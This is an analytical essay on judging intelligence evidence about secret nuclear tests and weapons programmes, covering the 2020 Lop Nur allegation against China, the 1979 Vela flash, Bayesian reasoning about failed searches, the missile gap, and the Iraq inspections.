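How strong the evidence must be depends on the decision it informs. Asking a country for an explanation does little harm even if the suspicion is wrong. If a needless request does a fifth as much harm as a missed test, officials should ask once the probability of a test exceeds 1/6, or about 17 percent. Some AI developers likewise add safeguards once they "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability in a model.

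Nobody can measure these harms exactly, and the people who make an accusation may not be the ones who suffer from a mistake. An official risks little by making a claim nobody can disprove, so his threshold may be much lower than the one that would suit everybody else. The formula also leaves out the option of publishing the evidence with an honest probability.

### The accusation against China

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the US government was "aware that China has conducted nuclear explosive tests". According to Michigan Public (2026), he said that one took place on 22 June 2020 and that China had used a technique called decoupling to hide its activities. He also said China was preparing tests with yields equivalent to hundreds of tons of TNT.

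Earlier US statements had been weaker. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, notes that the State Department had said China "probably" carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018, without concluding that it had broken the test ban. DiNanno dropped the "probably" and gave neither a probability nor a confidence level for his accusation. Directive 203 applies to intelligence analysts and does not restrict how diplomats word their speeches.

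The accusation concerns the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which China and the United States signed in 1996 but have not ratified. The treaty is not in force, but its monitoring network already operates. On the day of the speech, the organisation that runs the network said its stations can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. It added that they had detected nothing on 22 June 2020 "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" (CTBTO, 2026).

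On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave more details at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. Brumfiel (2026), in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, reports that the evidence was a magnitude 2.75 seismic event that a station in Kazakhstan recorded from about 450 miles (720 kilometers) away. Yeaw said he saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". ThePrint identifies the station as PS23 in the treaty network.

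CTBTO (2026) said in a second statement the same day that the network had detected two very small events at 9:18 a.m. Universal Time, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the organisation said nobody could confidently tell from its data alone what had caused them.

Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the organisation first reported nothing and then, 11 days later, reported two events. The statements are compatible if the first meant only that no signal could be identified as a nuclear explosion, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that nothing happened.

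China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing. That suspicion is understandable, because President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others, but a possible motive for the accusation has no bearing on what caused the tremor.

### From a tremor to a nuclear test

A claim that China tested a nuclear device in 2020 is true only if the tremor came from an explosion, the explosion was nuclear, and it happened at a place where China could have set it off. The seismic record gives some support to the first condition and very little to the other two.

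Seismologists can compare two kinds of wave to help tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outward, which mainly produces compressional waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, and this usually produces stronger shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, found strong compressional waves in the recording from Kazakhstan, which is consistent with an explosion. But earthquakes send out shear waves unevenly, so a single station may lie in a direction where they are weak, and background noise can hide them in a faint recording. NORSAR warned that natural earthquakes can look similar, especially with only one good station, and concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

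The method works well for larger events. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, found that the waves from a magnitude 4.8 event close to the test site resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of past nuclear tests. China's ten documented tests between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to Dengler (2026), in *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe*. Ground motion increases tenfold with each unit of magnitude, so the weakest of those tests shook the ground about 140 times as strongly as the 2020 event.

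The location is also doubtful. NORSAR said it could not locate the origin precisely, and Osugi points out that the coordinates the treaty organisation gave for the two events are more than 100 kilometers from the Lop Nur test site and nearly 60 kilometers from each other. An explosion and the collapse of the cavity it leaves can produce two shocks in quick succession, but the second event could not be such a collapse if the coordinates are accurate. Inaccurate coordinates would be poor evidence that either event happened at the test site. Yeaw spoke of "a singular explosion", which leaves one of the two events unexplained.

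Small tremors are common in that part of China. In the preprint *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) reprocessed the network's data for a large area around Lop Nur, looking for faint signals that resembled recordings of known events. The organisation's reviewed catalogue lists one event in the area that day, at 10:38, more than an hour after the disputed signals. Kitov considers this magnitude 3.87 event too strong to be mistaken for the alleged test. The reprocessing found 12 possible events that day and 30 over three days, all of which an analyst would still have to review. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 6:00 and 15:00 Universal Time, which suggested to Kitov that most came from open-pit mines and other industry.

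The disputed events also fell within those hours. Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that Yeaw answered this point in a speech on 23 February by saying that the signals indicated a single explosion, which is not typical of mining. Mines usually fire a row of charges with short delays between them, so this is a reasonable argument against an ordinary quarry blast, but it does not exclude an earthquake or a single large chemical charge.

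In that speech Yeaw called the event "a probable explosion". Six days earlier he had said he saw very little possibility that it was anything else. The directive defines "probable" as 55 to 80 percent, while "very little possibility" of an alternative suggests 95 percent or more. He may not have intended a change, but the weaker wording fits the published evidence better.

Even if there was an explosion, the tremor cannot show that it was nuclear. Christopher Wright, an independent analyst, told *Science* that a chemical explosion of a few tons could have produced the tremor (*Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing*, 2026). Nuclear powers also use their old test sites for non-nuclear work. The United States detonates chemical explosives in its Nevada tunnels, sometimes with small amounts of plutonium that never start a chain reaction. If China does similar work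 at Lop Nur, an explosion there would not by itself breach the test ban.

A rough calculation shows how much these gaps matter. Suppose one in five tremors like this comes from an explosion, and the wave pattern is ten times as likely from an explosion as from an earthquake. The odds of an explosion then rise from 1:4 to 10:4, or about 71 percent. If half of such explosions are nuclear, the chance of a nuclear test is about 36 percent. These inputs are invented, and a reader who thinks China very likely to cheat would choose higher ones. To reach an 80 percent threshold with these inputs, the officials would need further evidence that is about seven times as likely if there was a nuclear test as if there was not.

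A 1997 case offers a precedent for caution. That August, US officials suspected Russia of a nuclear test at its Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya, after a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 coincided with activity there. Seismologists used recordings from several stations to place the tremor under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometers from the site. By November the CIA had accepted that it was not a nuclear test. Ground motion was more than five times as strong as at Lop Nur in 2020, and data from the extra stations settled the question.

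### What satellites saw

In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a CSIS study, Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020. They saw no significant change and judged that the images neither supported nor disproved the allegation. That conclusion is right, because a small explosion deep in a tunnel may leave no mark on the surface, trucks could have come and gone in the three months between the images, and China could have used another part of the very large site.

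Since 2020, analysts studying images of China have seen new tunnels, drilling rigs about 30 meters tall and more staff housing. Renny Babiarz, who analyses such images, told *Science* that two recently dug shafts are "most likely" for tests with a nuclear yield. This makes DiNanno's claim about preparations more plausible, but a country can also dig tunnels for permitted experiments, or to be ready in case another country tests first. The digging is weak evidence about whether China conducted a nuclear test on one particular afternoon in 2020.

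### Why a blast in a cavity looks small

In an ordinary underground test, engineers bury the device in close contact with the rock. The explosion crushes the nearest rock and permanently pushes back the rock beyond it, which sends out strong seismic waves. In a decoupled test, the device sits in a large underground chamber. The hot gas expands before it reaches the walls and spreads its force over a wide surface, which puts much less pressure on the rock. If the pressure is low enough, the rock flexes and springs back instead of breaking, and the seismic waves are much weaker.

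The drop in signal strength depends on the rock and the shape of the space. Citing a 2012 US National Academies study, Liang reports that the greatest reduction on record made an explosion in salt look 70 times smaller, and that the factor in hard rock would be 20 to 40. Kitov gives a factor of about 5 to 10 for chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like spaces. Sources disagree about the ground at Lop Nur. Rodgers and Bermudez call it suitable because the site is on a salt lake, while Liang notes that China's known tests there were in granite and other rock.

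Osugi cites a NORSAR estimate that the signal corresponds to 3 to 15 tonnes of explosive if there was no cavity. If a cavity weakened the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, the real yield would be 60 to 600 tonnes. In a simple tunnel, it might be 15 to 150 tonnes. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, told NPR that if the signal came from a nuclear explosion, the yield was perhaps tens of tonnes. If China had used a large cavity, he said, it could have been hundreds of tonnes, possibly a kilotonne.

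Decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the blast, explains how a substantial test could leave only a faint tremor. It does not make the tremor better evidence of a test, because a small earthquake leaves one too. Officials would need other evidence that a cavity existed, such as intercepted conversations or a report from someone who had been inside, and they have not published any.

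On 30 September 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to study this problem. NNSA (2026) says the experiment was "especially focused" on detecting decoupled explosions. Researchers recorded ground motion, low-frequency sound, electromagnetic signals and traces of gas, and used radioactive tracers that samplers could detect. Because they know exactly what exploded and where, they can check whether their computer models predict the right signals and adjust the software that searches for such explosions.

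Although the experiment was not meant to establish whether China tested in 2020, it could help indirectly if it shows that an explosion in a chamber produces a wave pattern that the recording from Kazakhstan either has or lacks. It also shows that a non-nuclear explosion in a tunnel at a nuclear test site can have an innocent purpose.

When NNSA announced the experiment, it wrote that the United States had "determined" that China conducted a decoupled test in June 2020. The announcement gave no new evidence and linked only to DiNanno's February speech. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability* (2026) repeated China's earlier reply that the allegation was "entirely unfounded". The official wording had become firmer over the year, but the public evidence was still the two small signals that outside experts could not explain with confidence.

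### The flash of September 1979

A much older dispute began with a stronger signal. On 22 September 1979, a US Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash somewhere over the South Atlantic or the southern Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in the air produces this pattern because its shock wave briefly becomes opaque and hides the fireball, dimming the light until the wave cools and turns transparent. All 41 double flashes that Vela satellites had previously recorded came from nuclear explosions. Suspicion fell on Israel, possibly acting with South African help.

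The White House asked a panel of scientists under Jack Ruina, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to look for other explanations. In earlier explosions, the readings from the satellite's two light sensors had kept a steady relation to each other, but this time they diverged during the second flash. A distant explosion should look much the same to both sensors, while an object close to the satellite might not. The panel suggested in 1980 that a tiny meteoroid had struck the satellite and knocked off particles that reflected sunlight into the sensors. It concluded that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion, though it could not rule one out.

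Many government scientists disagreed. The Naval Research Laboratory found underwater sounds that it thought were evidence of a nuclear explosion, though aircraft searching for radioactive debris found none. President Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a bomb, but the entry was not published until 2010.

Two later reanalyses favour a test. In 2017 Christopher Wright and the Swedish physicist Lars-Erik De Geer argued that the light fitted a nuclear explosion and that a meteoroid was a very unlikely explanation. A year later they reexamined the underwater sounds and the iodine-131 recorded in the thyroids of Australian sheep in the weeks after the flash. Iodine-131 is a product of nuclear fission that loses half its activity every eight days, so it could not have been left over from tests in earlier years. Winds could have carried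 it from the suspected area to Australia. No state has admitted to a test, and some of the US record is still secret, but the case for an explosion now looks considerably better than the case for the panel's meteoroid.

Wright's doubts about the Lop Nur claim are consistent with his position on the double flash, because few things other than a nuclear explosion produce such a flash, whereas earthquakes and quarry blasts often produce small tremors. Other kinds of evidence also give some support to a nuclear explanation for the flash. No government has announced detecting radioactive gas or debris from Lop Nur, which would be the best evidence that an explosion there was nuclear.

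Politics may have influenced the official position in both cases. Carter's government would have faced an awkward choice over sanctions if it had accused Israel, so a false accusation would have been damaging. An American government that wants to resume testing, or to bring China into arms talks, has less to lose from accusing China. These motives don't establish what happened, but they are a reason to assess the evidence separately from the government's conclusion.

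### When the evidence is secret

US officials may know more about Lop Nur than they have published. *Science* lists evidence they might have, including photographs of a steel vessel before installation, intercepted conversations between Chinese weapons scientists, and radioactive particles collected by a US aircraft. When NPR asked Yeaw whether there was evidence beyond the seismic readings, he declined to answer. Officials often have good reason to withhold such evidence, since publishing an intercept reveals which communications are being monitored.

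A reader can still treat the accusation as evidence and ask how likely the government would be to make it if there had been no test. American officials were right about the Syrian reactor and wrong about Iraq's weapons. In both cases they relied partly on sources the public could not examine, though they did publish photographs from inside the Syrian building. Less public evidence supports the China claim than supported either of those.

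Confirmation by others would help if they had evidence of their own. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, a Polish analysis from mid-February, noted that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the allegation. The treaty organisation confirmed that there were signals at 9:18, but Yeaw's evidence came from a station in the same network. The confirmation therefore shows that officials did not invent the recording, but it does not make their interpretation of it more likely.

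China could also do more to answer the accusation. Paul Richards, a seismologist at Columbia University, told *Science* that Chinese seismologists surely have recordings from closer stations, and suggested encouraging China to point outsiders to them. According to Yeaw, China has refused to allow monitoring stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States allows near its Nevada test site. The refusal is suspicious but is only weak evidence of a test, because China is generally secretive about its nuclear forces and might well refuse even if it had not tested.

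If the treaty were in force, the United States could request an on-site inspection, where a team might find a cavity, damaged rock or radioactive gas. The treaty cannot enter into force until nine more states ratify it, including China and the United States. For now, the public evidence justifies saying that something shook the ground near Lop Nur and that it may have been an explosion. It would also justify asking China for its recordings, which requires much weaker evidence than announcing that a nuclear test took place.

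## When does finding nothing show that nothing is there?

On 6 June 2002, at NATO headquarters in Brussels, a reporter asked the US defence secretary why he thought the danger from terrorists and weapons of mass destruction was worse than the facts showed. Rumsfeld (2002), in *Press Conference*, replied that he had once reviewed the intelligence on several important countries and found that the United States had learned of some significant events two, four, six and even 13 years after they happened. He summed this up with a saying already popular among scientists, "the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence".

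The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" sensibly warns against assuming that an intelligence file is complete, but Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that it is usually false as a rule of reasoning. If tracks in the snow around a cabin would make it more likely that a bear has visited, then clean snow must make it less likely. The effect may be very small, and Stephens does not give its size in this argument.

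Seeing no bear tracks in the snow is evidence that no bear came only if someone looked for them. A person who never checks the snow will see no tracks whether or not a bear came. The observer also has to consider everything else he knows. If he knows that a friend always covers up bear tracks, clean snow is no evidence either way.

Stephens presents the saying as Rumsfeld's comment on United Nations inspectors' failure to find weapons in Iraq. That is a mistake, because the inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002.

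### The arithmetic of a failed search

How far a failed search should lower an estimate depends on the detection probability, the chance that the search would find the thing if it were there. Call this d, and call the prior probability p. If searchers never report something that isn't there, they can find nothing in two ways. The thing may be there and they miss it, which has probability p × (1 − d). Or there may be nothing to find, which has probability 1 − p. Together these come to 1 − pd. The probability that the thing is there after all is the share of that total in which the searchers missed it:

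probability after a failed search = p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

Suppose analysts think there is a 50 percent chance that a site contains a secret plant, and a search finds nothing. If the search had a 90 percent chance of detecting a plant that was there, the probability falls to 0.05/0.55, or about 9 percent. If it had only a 20 percent chance, the probability falls to 0.40/0.90, or about 44 percent.

The rule is simpler with odds, because a failed search multiplies them by 1 − d. This is the likelihood ratio for finding nothing.

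| Probability before the search | After a failed search with d = 20% | d = 50% | d = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 9% |
| 90% | 88% | 82% | 47% |

People who start with very different estimates can therefore still disagree after a very good search, even if none of them makes an arithmetic error. Someone who was 90 percent sure that the plant existed should now think it about as likely as not, while someone who started at 50 percent should now think it very unlikely.

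In practice, d, the probability that a search finds something that exists, is hard to estimate. The best way is to run the same search on things known to exist and measure the fraction it finds.

### Ten searches with the same blind spot

Ten weak searches can be as good as one strong one if they are independent. If each has a 20 percent chance of detecting a capability that exists, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. Ten misses would then lower a 50 percent estimate that the capability exists to about 10 percent.

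Searches are often not independent, so repeating them may not reveal what the first one missed. The physicist Arthur Eddington imagined a scientist who fishes with a net of two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is shorter than two inches. More casts of the same net would not correct him, because smaller creatures would still slip through.

Suppose a secret plant, if it exists, has a 40 percent chance of being deep underground, where satellites cannot see it. If it is anywhere else, each set of images has a 90 percent chance of showing it. The first set misses an existing plant with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 46 percent, so if it shows nothing, an initial 50 percent estimate that the plant exists falls to about 32 percent. A second set that shows nothing lowers the estimate to about 29 percent, and further sets hardly change it. An analyst who wrongly treated ten such sets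 as independent would put the chance of a plant at about 1 in 2,400. To get below 29 percent, analysts need a method that can detect an underground plant, such as air sampling or an informant.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental missiles much faster than the United States, and they called its supposed lead the missile gap. According to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the CIA had forecast in 1960 that the Soviet Union would have 150 missiles on launchers by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy had forecast 50 and the Air Force 200.

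By then some analysts already had doubts. According to an official recollection released by the Department of Defense, an interagency working group looked for launch sites in early 1960. In April the group reported that the only operational one was the test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan.

CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the intelligence agencies' joint estimate of 7 June, gave a probable Soviet force of 50 to 100 missile launchers at 10 to 15 sites. Yet the agencies could not confirm the location of a single launcher outside the test range. They wrote that either their coverage was poor and Soviet security good, or the Soviet Union had not deployed many missiles, and that they could not be sure which.

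The armed services were more certain, and they disagreed mainly about d. The Army and Navy argued that the Soviet missile was about twice the size of the American Atlas and depended on railways, so a substantial building programme would have been a major undertaking that US intelligence would have noticed. They therefore took the "near absence of evidence" as support for their estimate of "a few" launchers. The Air Force thought d was low because of Soviet secrecy and the large areas that nobody had photographed well. It said that no one could expect to identify more than a small part of the programme, and it estimated at least 120 launchers. The State Department's intelligence director wanted the estimate to include the largest force that the evidence allowed, which he put at 200.

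Better coverage came over the summer, much of it from Corona, the first American photographic satellite. By 21 September the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the territory where launchers were most likely to be, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a reprint of the new estimate. They found that many suspected sites had no missile complex, and they positively identified three complexes, all still under construction. The most advanced, at Yur'ya, would probably not be complete until early 1962. The agencies cut their estimate of the current force to between 10 and 25 launchers.

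A rough calculation shows why half coverage was enough for such a large cut. Suppose the Soviet Union had 10 operational complexes scattered evenly over the likely territory. The chance that all 10 were in the half without good coverage is (1/2)^10, or about 1 in 1,000. With only three complexes, the chance of missing them all is 1 in 8. The search was therefore strong evidence against a large force but weak evidence against a small one. The agencies reasoned similarly and set the upper figure of 25 to allow for a few missed complexes.

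This assumes that the complexes were scattered independently. If Soviet planners had put all 10 in one region, the chance that this region lay in the half without good coverage would have been about one in two. But the new photographs had revealed three large construction sites, at least one of which nobody had previously suspected, which gave some reason to trust that the search could find such sites in the areas it covered.

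The Air Force still estimated about 50 launchers, partly because it thought Moscow's aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial force. Later evidence suggests that the Soviet Union had four launchers, all at Plesetsk in the north, besides the pads at the test range. The Army and Navy had come closest to the total, though they had also thought a site at Plesetsk unlikely.

### No digging at Matiran

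Unlike the missile estimates, which covered a whole country, a case from Iran let analysts concentrate on a single address. In February 2015 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, announced that the government had built a secret underground enrichment plant in a suburb of Tehran between 2004 and 2008. The site belonged to Matiran, a company that makes identity documents. The group showed a photograph of a heavy door that it said was for the plant.

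In *Commercial Satellite Imagery*, Lewis explains how he and his colleagues checked the claim. Builders usually make a large underground hall by digging a pit, putting up the building inside it and covering it with earth, as Iran did at Natanz. They can also tunnel sideways into a mountain, but the ground at Matiran is flat. None of the many satellite images from the years of the supposed construction show a pit or any significant construction. They also don't show the ventilation structures and electrical substation that such a plant would need. Iran could have camouflaged these once they were finished, but it would have had trouble hiding them during construction.

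The absence of digging is strong evidence against the exiles' claim because a pit big enough for an enrichment hall stays open for months. If the images had a 90 percent chance of showing the pit, someone who gave the claim a 30 percent chance of being true should have lowered this to about 4 percent. But Lewis did not claim that the images had conclusively disproved the story. Workers could in principle have dug down from inside an existing building and taken the earth away in trucks, and even a hundred images from above would have missed that.

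The door was more useful. The full photograph showed windows, so the door was above ground when it was photographed. The file's metadata suggested that it was one of a set of advertising pictures from GMP, a safe manufacturer, and the team matched the background to one of the company's warehouses. Lewis says with high confidence that the door was neither installed at Matiran nor waiting to be installed there. This removes one of the main reasons for thinking there was a plant, and so lowers p, but it does not show that there was no plant. The missing pit lowers the estimate through d.

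Sometimes analysts can do better still by finding out what a building is. A former IAEA official told the Associated Press that a large building at Hasaka in Syria was a centrifuge plant of the kind Libya had bought. Lewis and his colleagues matched a satellite picture of the building with photographs of a textile factory that East German engineers had built, and a German reporter later interviewed the engineer in charge. The innocent explanation accounted for the building's shape and origin, so nobody had to search it for centrifuges.

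### When people treat silence as proof

Some officials have gone further than Rumsfeld's saying and argued that a lack of evidence shows that the danger is real. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an essay on probability, takes an example from a book by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. On 21 February 1942 Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, testified to a congressional committee about Japanese Americans. When a questioner pointed out that they had committed no sabotage since the attack on Pearl Harbor eleven weeks earlier, Warren answered that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it suggested that they were waiting to strike together at a chosen moment. The government later interned about 120,000 people. A federal commission found in the 1980s that no Japanese American on the West Coast had committed a documented act of sabotage or espionage.

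The essay replies that a secret network might well hold off from sabotage, but sabotage is even less likely without a network, so the quiet weeks made a network less likely. Some readers objected in the comments that a few people might commit sabotage on their own, without any organisation. Weeks without sabotage are evidence against that possibility, and so make a disciplined network more likely relative to it.

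The objection is correct but helps Warren little, as an example shows. Suppose someone in December 1941 had thought there was a 60 percent chance of no saboteurs, a 30 percent chance of scattered ones and a 10 percent chance of a disciplined network. Suppose also that eleven quiet weeks were 100 percent likely with no saboteurs, 20 percent likely with scattered ones and 90 percent likely with a network. Multiplying each pair gives 60, 6 and 9 percent, which add up to 75. The chance of a network rises from 10 to 12 percent (9/75), while the chance of no saboteurs rises from 60 to 80 percent (60/75). Silence can therefore make a hidden network slightly more likely and still be good news overall. It could be the most ominous sign of all only if Warren had been nearly certain beforehand that there were saboteurs of some kind.

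Team B, a group of outside experts led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, made a similar argument in 1976. George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, had let them write their own assessment of Soviet strategy from the agency's secret files. They noted that the Soviet Union had spent heavily on ways to find submarines without listening for them, such as by detecting their wakes. US intelligence had not found such a system in service. Team B called this hard to understand after so much research, and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one.

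The spending was a fair reason to think a system more likely. The failure to find one added no support, because it was at least as likely if the research had failed as if it had succeeded. Soviet attack submarines did carry some instruments for detecting wakes, so the suggestion was not absurd. But no evidence has come out that the Soviet Union could reliably find American missile submarines, which was the capability that mattered.

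### Has someone hidden it?

States do deceive inspectors and satellites, so analysts can't reject the idea that a search found nothing because the weapons were hidden. It is a fair hypothesis when there is evidence of hiding apart from the failed search. U.S. intelligence agencies had such evidence in 1961. CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack, Annex C* (1961) reports that the Soviet Union moved missile equipment at night, harassed or rerouted Western observers, and used false addresses in telegrams to conceal where missile crews were stationed.

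Evidence of hiding lowers d, so a failed search reduces the estimate by less. If d falls to zero, the estimate stays at p, its value before the search. A failed search never raises the estimate above p, provided that the thing's presence would not make the traces rarer. The Soviet government also withheld the names of scientists who had won awards, and it would have been secretive whether it had ten missiles or a hundred. Its secrecy therefore made an empty search less reliable without making a large force more likely.

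A deception hypothesis should also predict something analysts can look for. A hidden missile complex would still have needed a rail line, and a hidden hall at Matiran would have needed power. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer similarly argues that missing evidence is useful to geologists, even though they seldom had much chance of finding any, because it leads them to investigate the other assumptions their hypothesis depends on. Weapons analysts can likewise ask how a state could have hidden a weapon or facility, then check for signs of that method.

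A claim that weapons are hidden becomes untestable when its supporters assume further concealment after every failed search, or count every result in its favour. The Air Force came close to this in June 1961, when it conceded that some of the suspected launch sites might prove mistaken but said that others would undoubtedly replace them. However, it cut its figure from at least 120 to about 50 after that summer's photographs, so evidence had some effect on its view.

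In January 2003 UN inspectors in Iraq told the Security Council that they had found "no smoking gun". Rumsfeld (2003), in *DoD News Briefing*, complained with some justification that opponents of a war would have asked for more inspections whatever the inspectors found. He also suggested that finding nothing new could be evidence that Iraq was not cooperating. For that to be true, finding weapons would have had to count in Iraq's favour, which US officials would not have accepted.

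Analysts can guard against this mistake by writing down, before a search begins, which result would lower their estimate and by how much. If no result would lower it, the search cannot test the claim.

### Sixteen weeks of inspections in Iraq

UN inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002, some weeks after the US intelligence estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They left on 18 March 2003, just before the invasion. The commission responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which no inspector had visited before. The IAEA handled nuclear matters separately and had made 218 inspections at 141 sites by 7 March.

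Blix's teams found a few banned items, including empty chemical warheads for rockets. They also ruled that one type of Iraqi missile flew farther than the permitted 150 kilometers, and began destroying those missiles. But they found no stockpile of chemical or biological weapons and no sign that production had resumed. The IAEA found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

About 320 of the 731 inspections were return visits, so the total overstates the number of independent searches. Inspectors had known about most of the sites since the 1990s, and a government with something to hide would be least likely to keep it there. A few trucks or one farm building can hold a significant quantity of germs or nerve gas. Experience also suggested a low probability of detection, d, for biological weapons, since inspectors had worked in Iraq for four years before it admitted in 1995 that it had made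 them.

The earlier calculation for October 2002 gave a 72 percent chance that Iraq had banned weapons if analysts treated the clues as weak, and 99 percent if they overcounted them. Suppose the 2003 inspections had a 30 percent chance of finding chemical or biological weapons if Iraq had them. Finding none should then have lowered the 72 percent estimate to about 64 percent. If that chance was 60 percent, the estimate should have fallen to about 51 percent. In either case, officials who had overcounted the evidence and started at 99 percent would still have been at least 97 percent sure, so the inspections would barely have changed their minds.

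The inspections should have changed the nuclear estimate more. A programme to enrich uranium needs imported equipment, trained staff and workshops, many of which the IAEA had catalogued in the 1990s, and uranium leaves particles that inspectors can sample. If d, the chance of detecting an existing programme, was 80 percent, finding nothing should have lowered a 50 percent estimate that one existed to about 17 percent.

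Inspectors also weakened the evidence that had made the estimates high. On 7 March the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents about uranium from Niger were not authentic and that the aluminium tubes were unlikely to be for centrifuges. In February a UN team had visited the building from Curveball's story and confirmed that the wall in the satellite images was solid. Blix said after the war that his teams had found something at only three of the sites intelligence services recommended, and that none of the finds were weapons of mass destruction.

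A failed search at a site recommended by a source is more informative than one at a site that inspectors chose themselves. It lowers both the chance that weapons are there and the credibility of everything else the source has reported. If all the clues from 2002 had been discredited, the estimate for chemical and biological weapons would have returned to the 60 percent that Iraq's history alone might have justified. The failed inspections would then have lowered it to between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the value of d. A careful analyst in March 2003 could therefore have thought that Iraq probably had no nuclear programme while being close to undecided about chemical and biological weapons.

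### Levi's case that doubt would have remained

Levi (2004), in *Uncertainty and WMD*, reached a similar view shortly after the Senate's report on the intelligence failure. He argued that better intelligence would have made the picture less clear, and saw no reason to think that more careful assessments would have produced conclusive evidence that Iraq had no weapons. He rejected as naive the conclusion of politicians in both parties that sound intelligence would have made the decision about war clear.

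Some critics thought the CIA had overlooked such evidence, because a number of Iraqis had said before the war that the weapons were gone. Levi replied that an Iraqi who said this faced no special risk from Saddam Hussein's government, whether he was lying or telling the truth, so his statement deserved little weight. An informant who accused the government risked his life, which he would be less likely to do for a lie. Levi made an exception for informants connected with the exile leader Ahmed Chalabi, who hoped to govern Iraq after an invasion. He also asked whether a hundred Iranians denying that their country had a nuclear weapons programme should change anyone's mind. If each denial is equally likely whether or not the programme exists, its likelihood ratio is one, and even a hundred denials leave the odds unchanged.

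This is convincing for public denials, which everyone in Iraq knew the government wanted to hear, but less convincing for what the scientists' relatives told the CIA. An Iraqi who secretly passed information to American intelligence was in danger even if the message was a denial. The relatives' statements should therefore have counted as some evidence, especially if several families who had not been in touch gave similar accounts.

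Levi also left out what the inspectors had learned by March 2003. His argument is strong for chemical and biological weapons, because even a good inspection might have missed a small stock. It is weaker for the nuclear programme, which had dominated the public case for war, because the IAEA had given good reason to doubt that the programme existed.

His larger complaint was that governments had stopped discussing how to act under uncertainty once officials began speaking more confidently in September 2002. He wanted them to decide whether a suspected state must prove its innocence or others must prove its guilt, and whether to treat obstruction of inspectors as a sign of hidden weapons. Rumsfeld (2002), in *Taking Decisions Based on Imperfect Information*, had given NATO ministers one answer on the day of his press conference, when he told them that "absolute proof" could not be a condition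 for acting.

A government can accept that principle and still think a war needs far stronger evidence than a demand for inspections does. The UN had already put much of the burden of proof on Iraq, which had to declare its weapons and account for those it said it had destroyed. But a state that destroyed weapons without keeping good records can't prove afterwards that it has none. Iraq's records were incomplete, and it had secretly destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991, so by 2003 it may not have been able to provide the proof that others demanded.

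## How do inspectors conclude that a state has no hidden programme?

The IAEA missed most of Iraq's nuclear workshops before 1991, which is why it knew them well by 2003. During the 1980s its inspectors went to the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year to check the fuel of the research reactors. They found all of it each time, including in November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment in other buildings at Tuwaitha and had started up a larger plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad.

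Iraq was using calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with huge magnets. The United States had enriched uranium this way in the Second World War, then dropped the method as inefficient and published many of the details. Hardly anyone was looking for another country using it. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to let inspectors go anywhere. In June 1991, a team near Fallujah chased a convoy leaving a military base and photographed calutron parts on the trucks while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the programme in July. Thousands of people had worked on it, but it had made only small amounts of low-enriched uranium.

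A state's declaration is correct if everything on it exists in the stated amount, and complete if it leaves nothing out. The IAEA had tested Iraq's declaration only for correctness, and its inspectors' reports about the reactor fuel had all been true. Iraq's comprehensive safeguards agreement covered all nuclear material in the country, so the agency had a legal basis for asking about undeclared material, but in practice inspectors went to agreed points in declared buildings.

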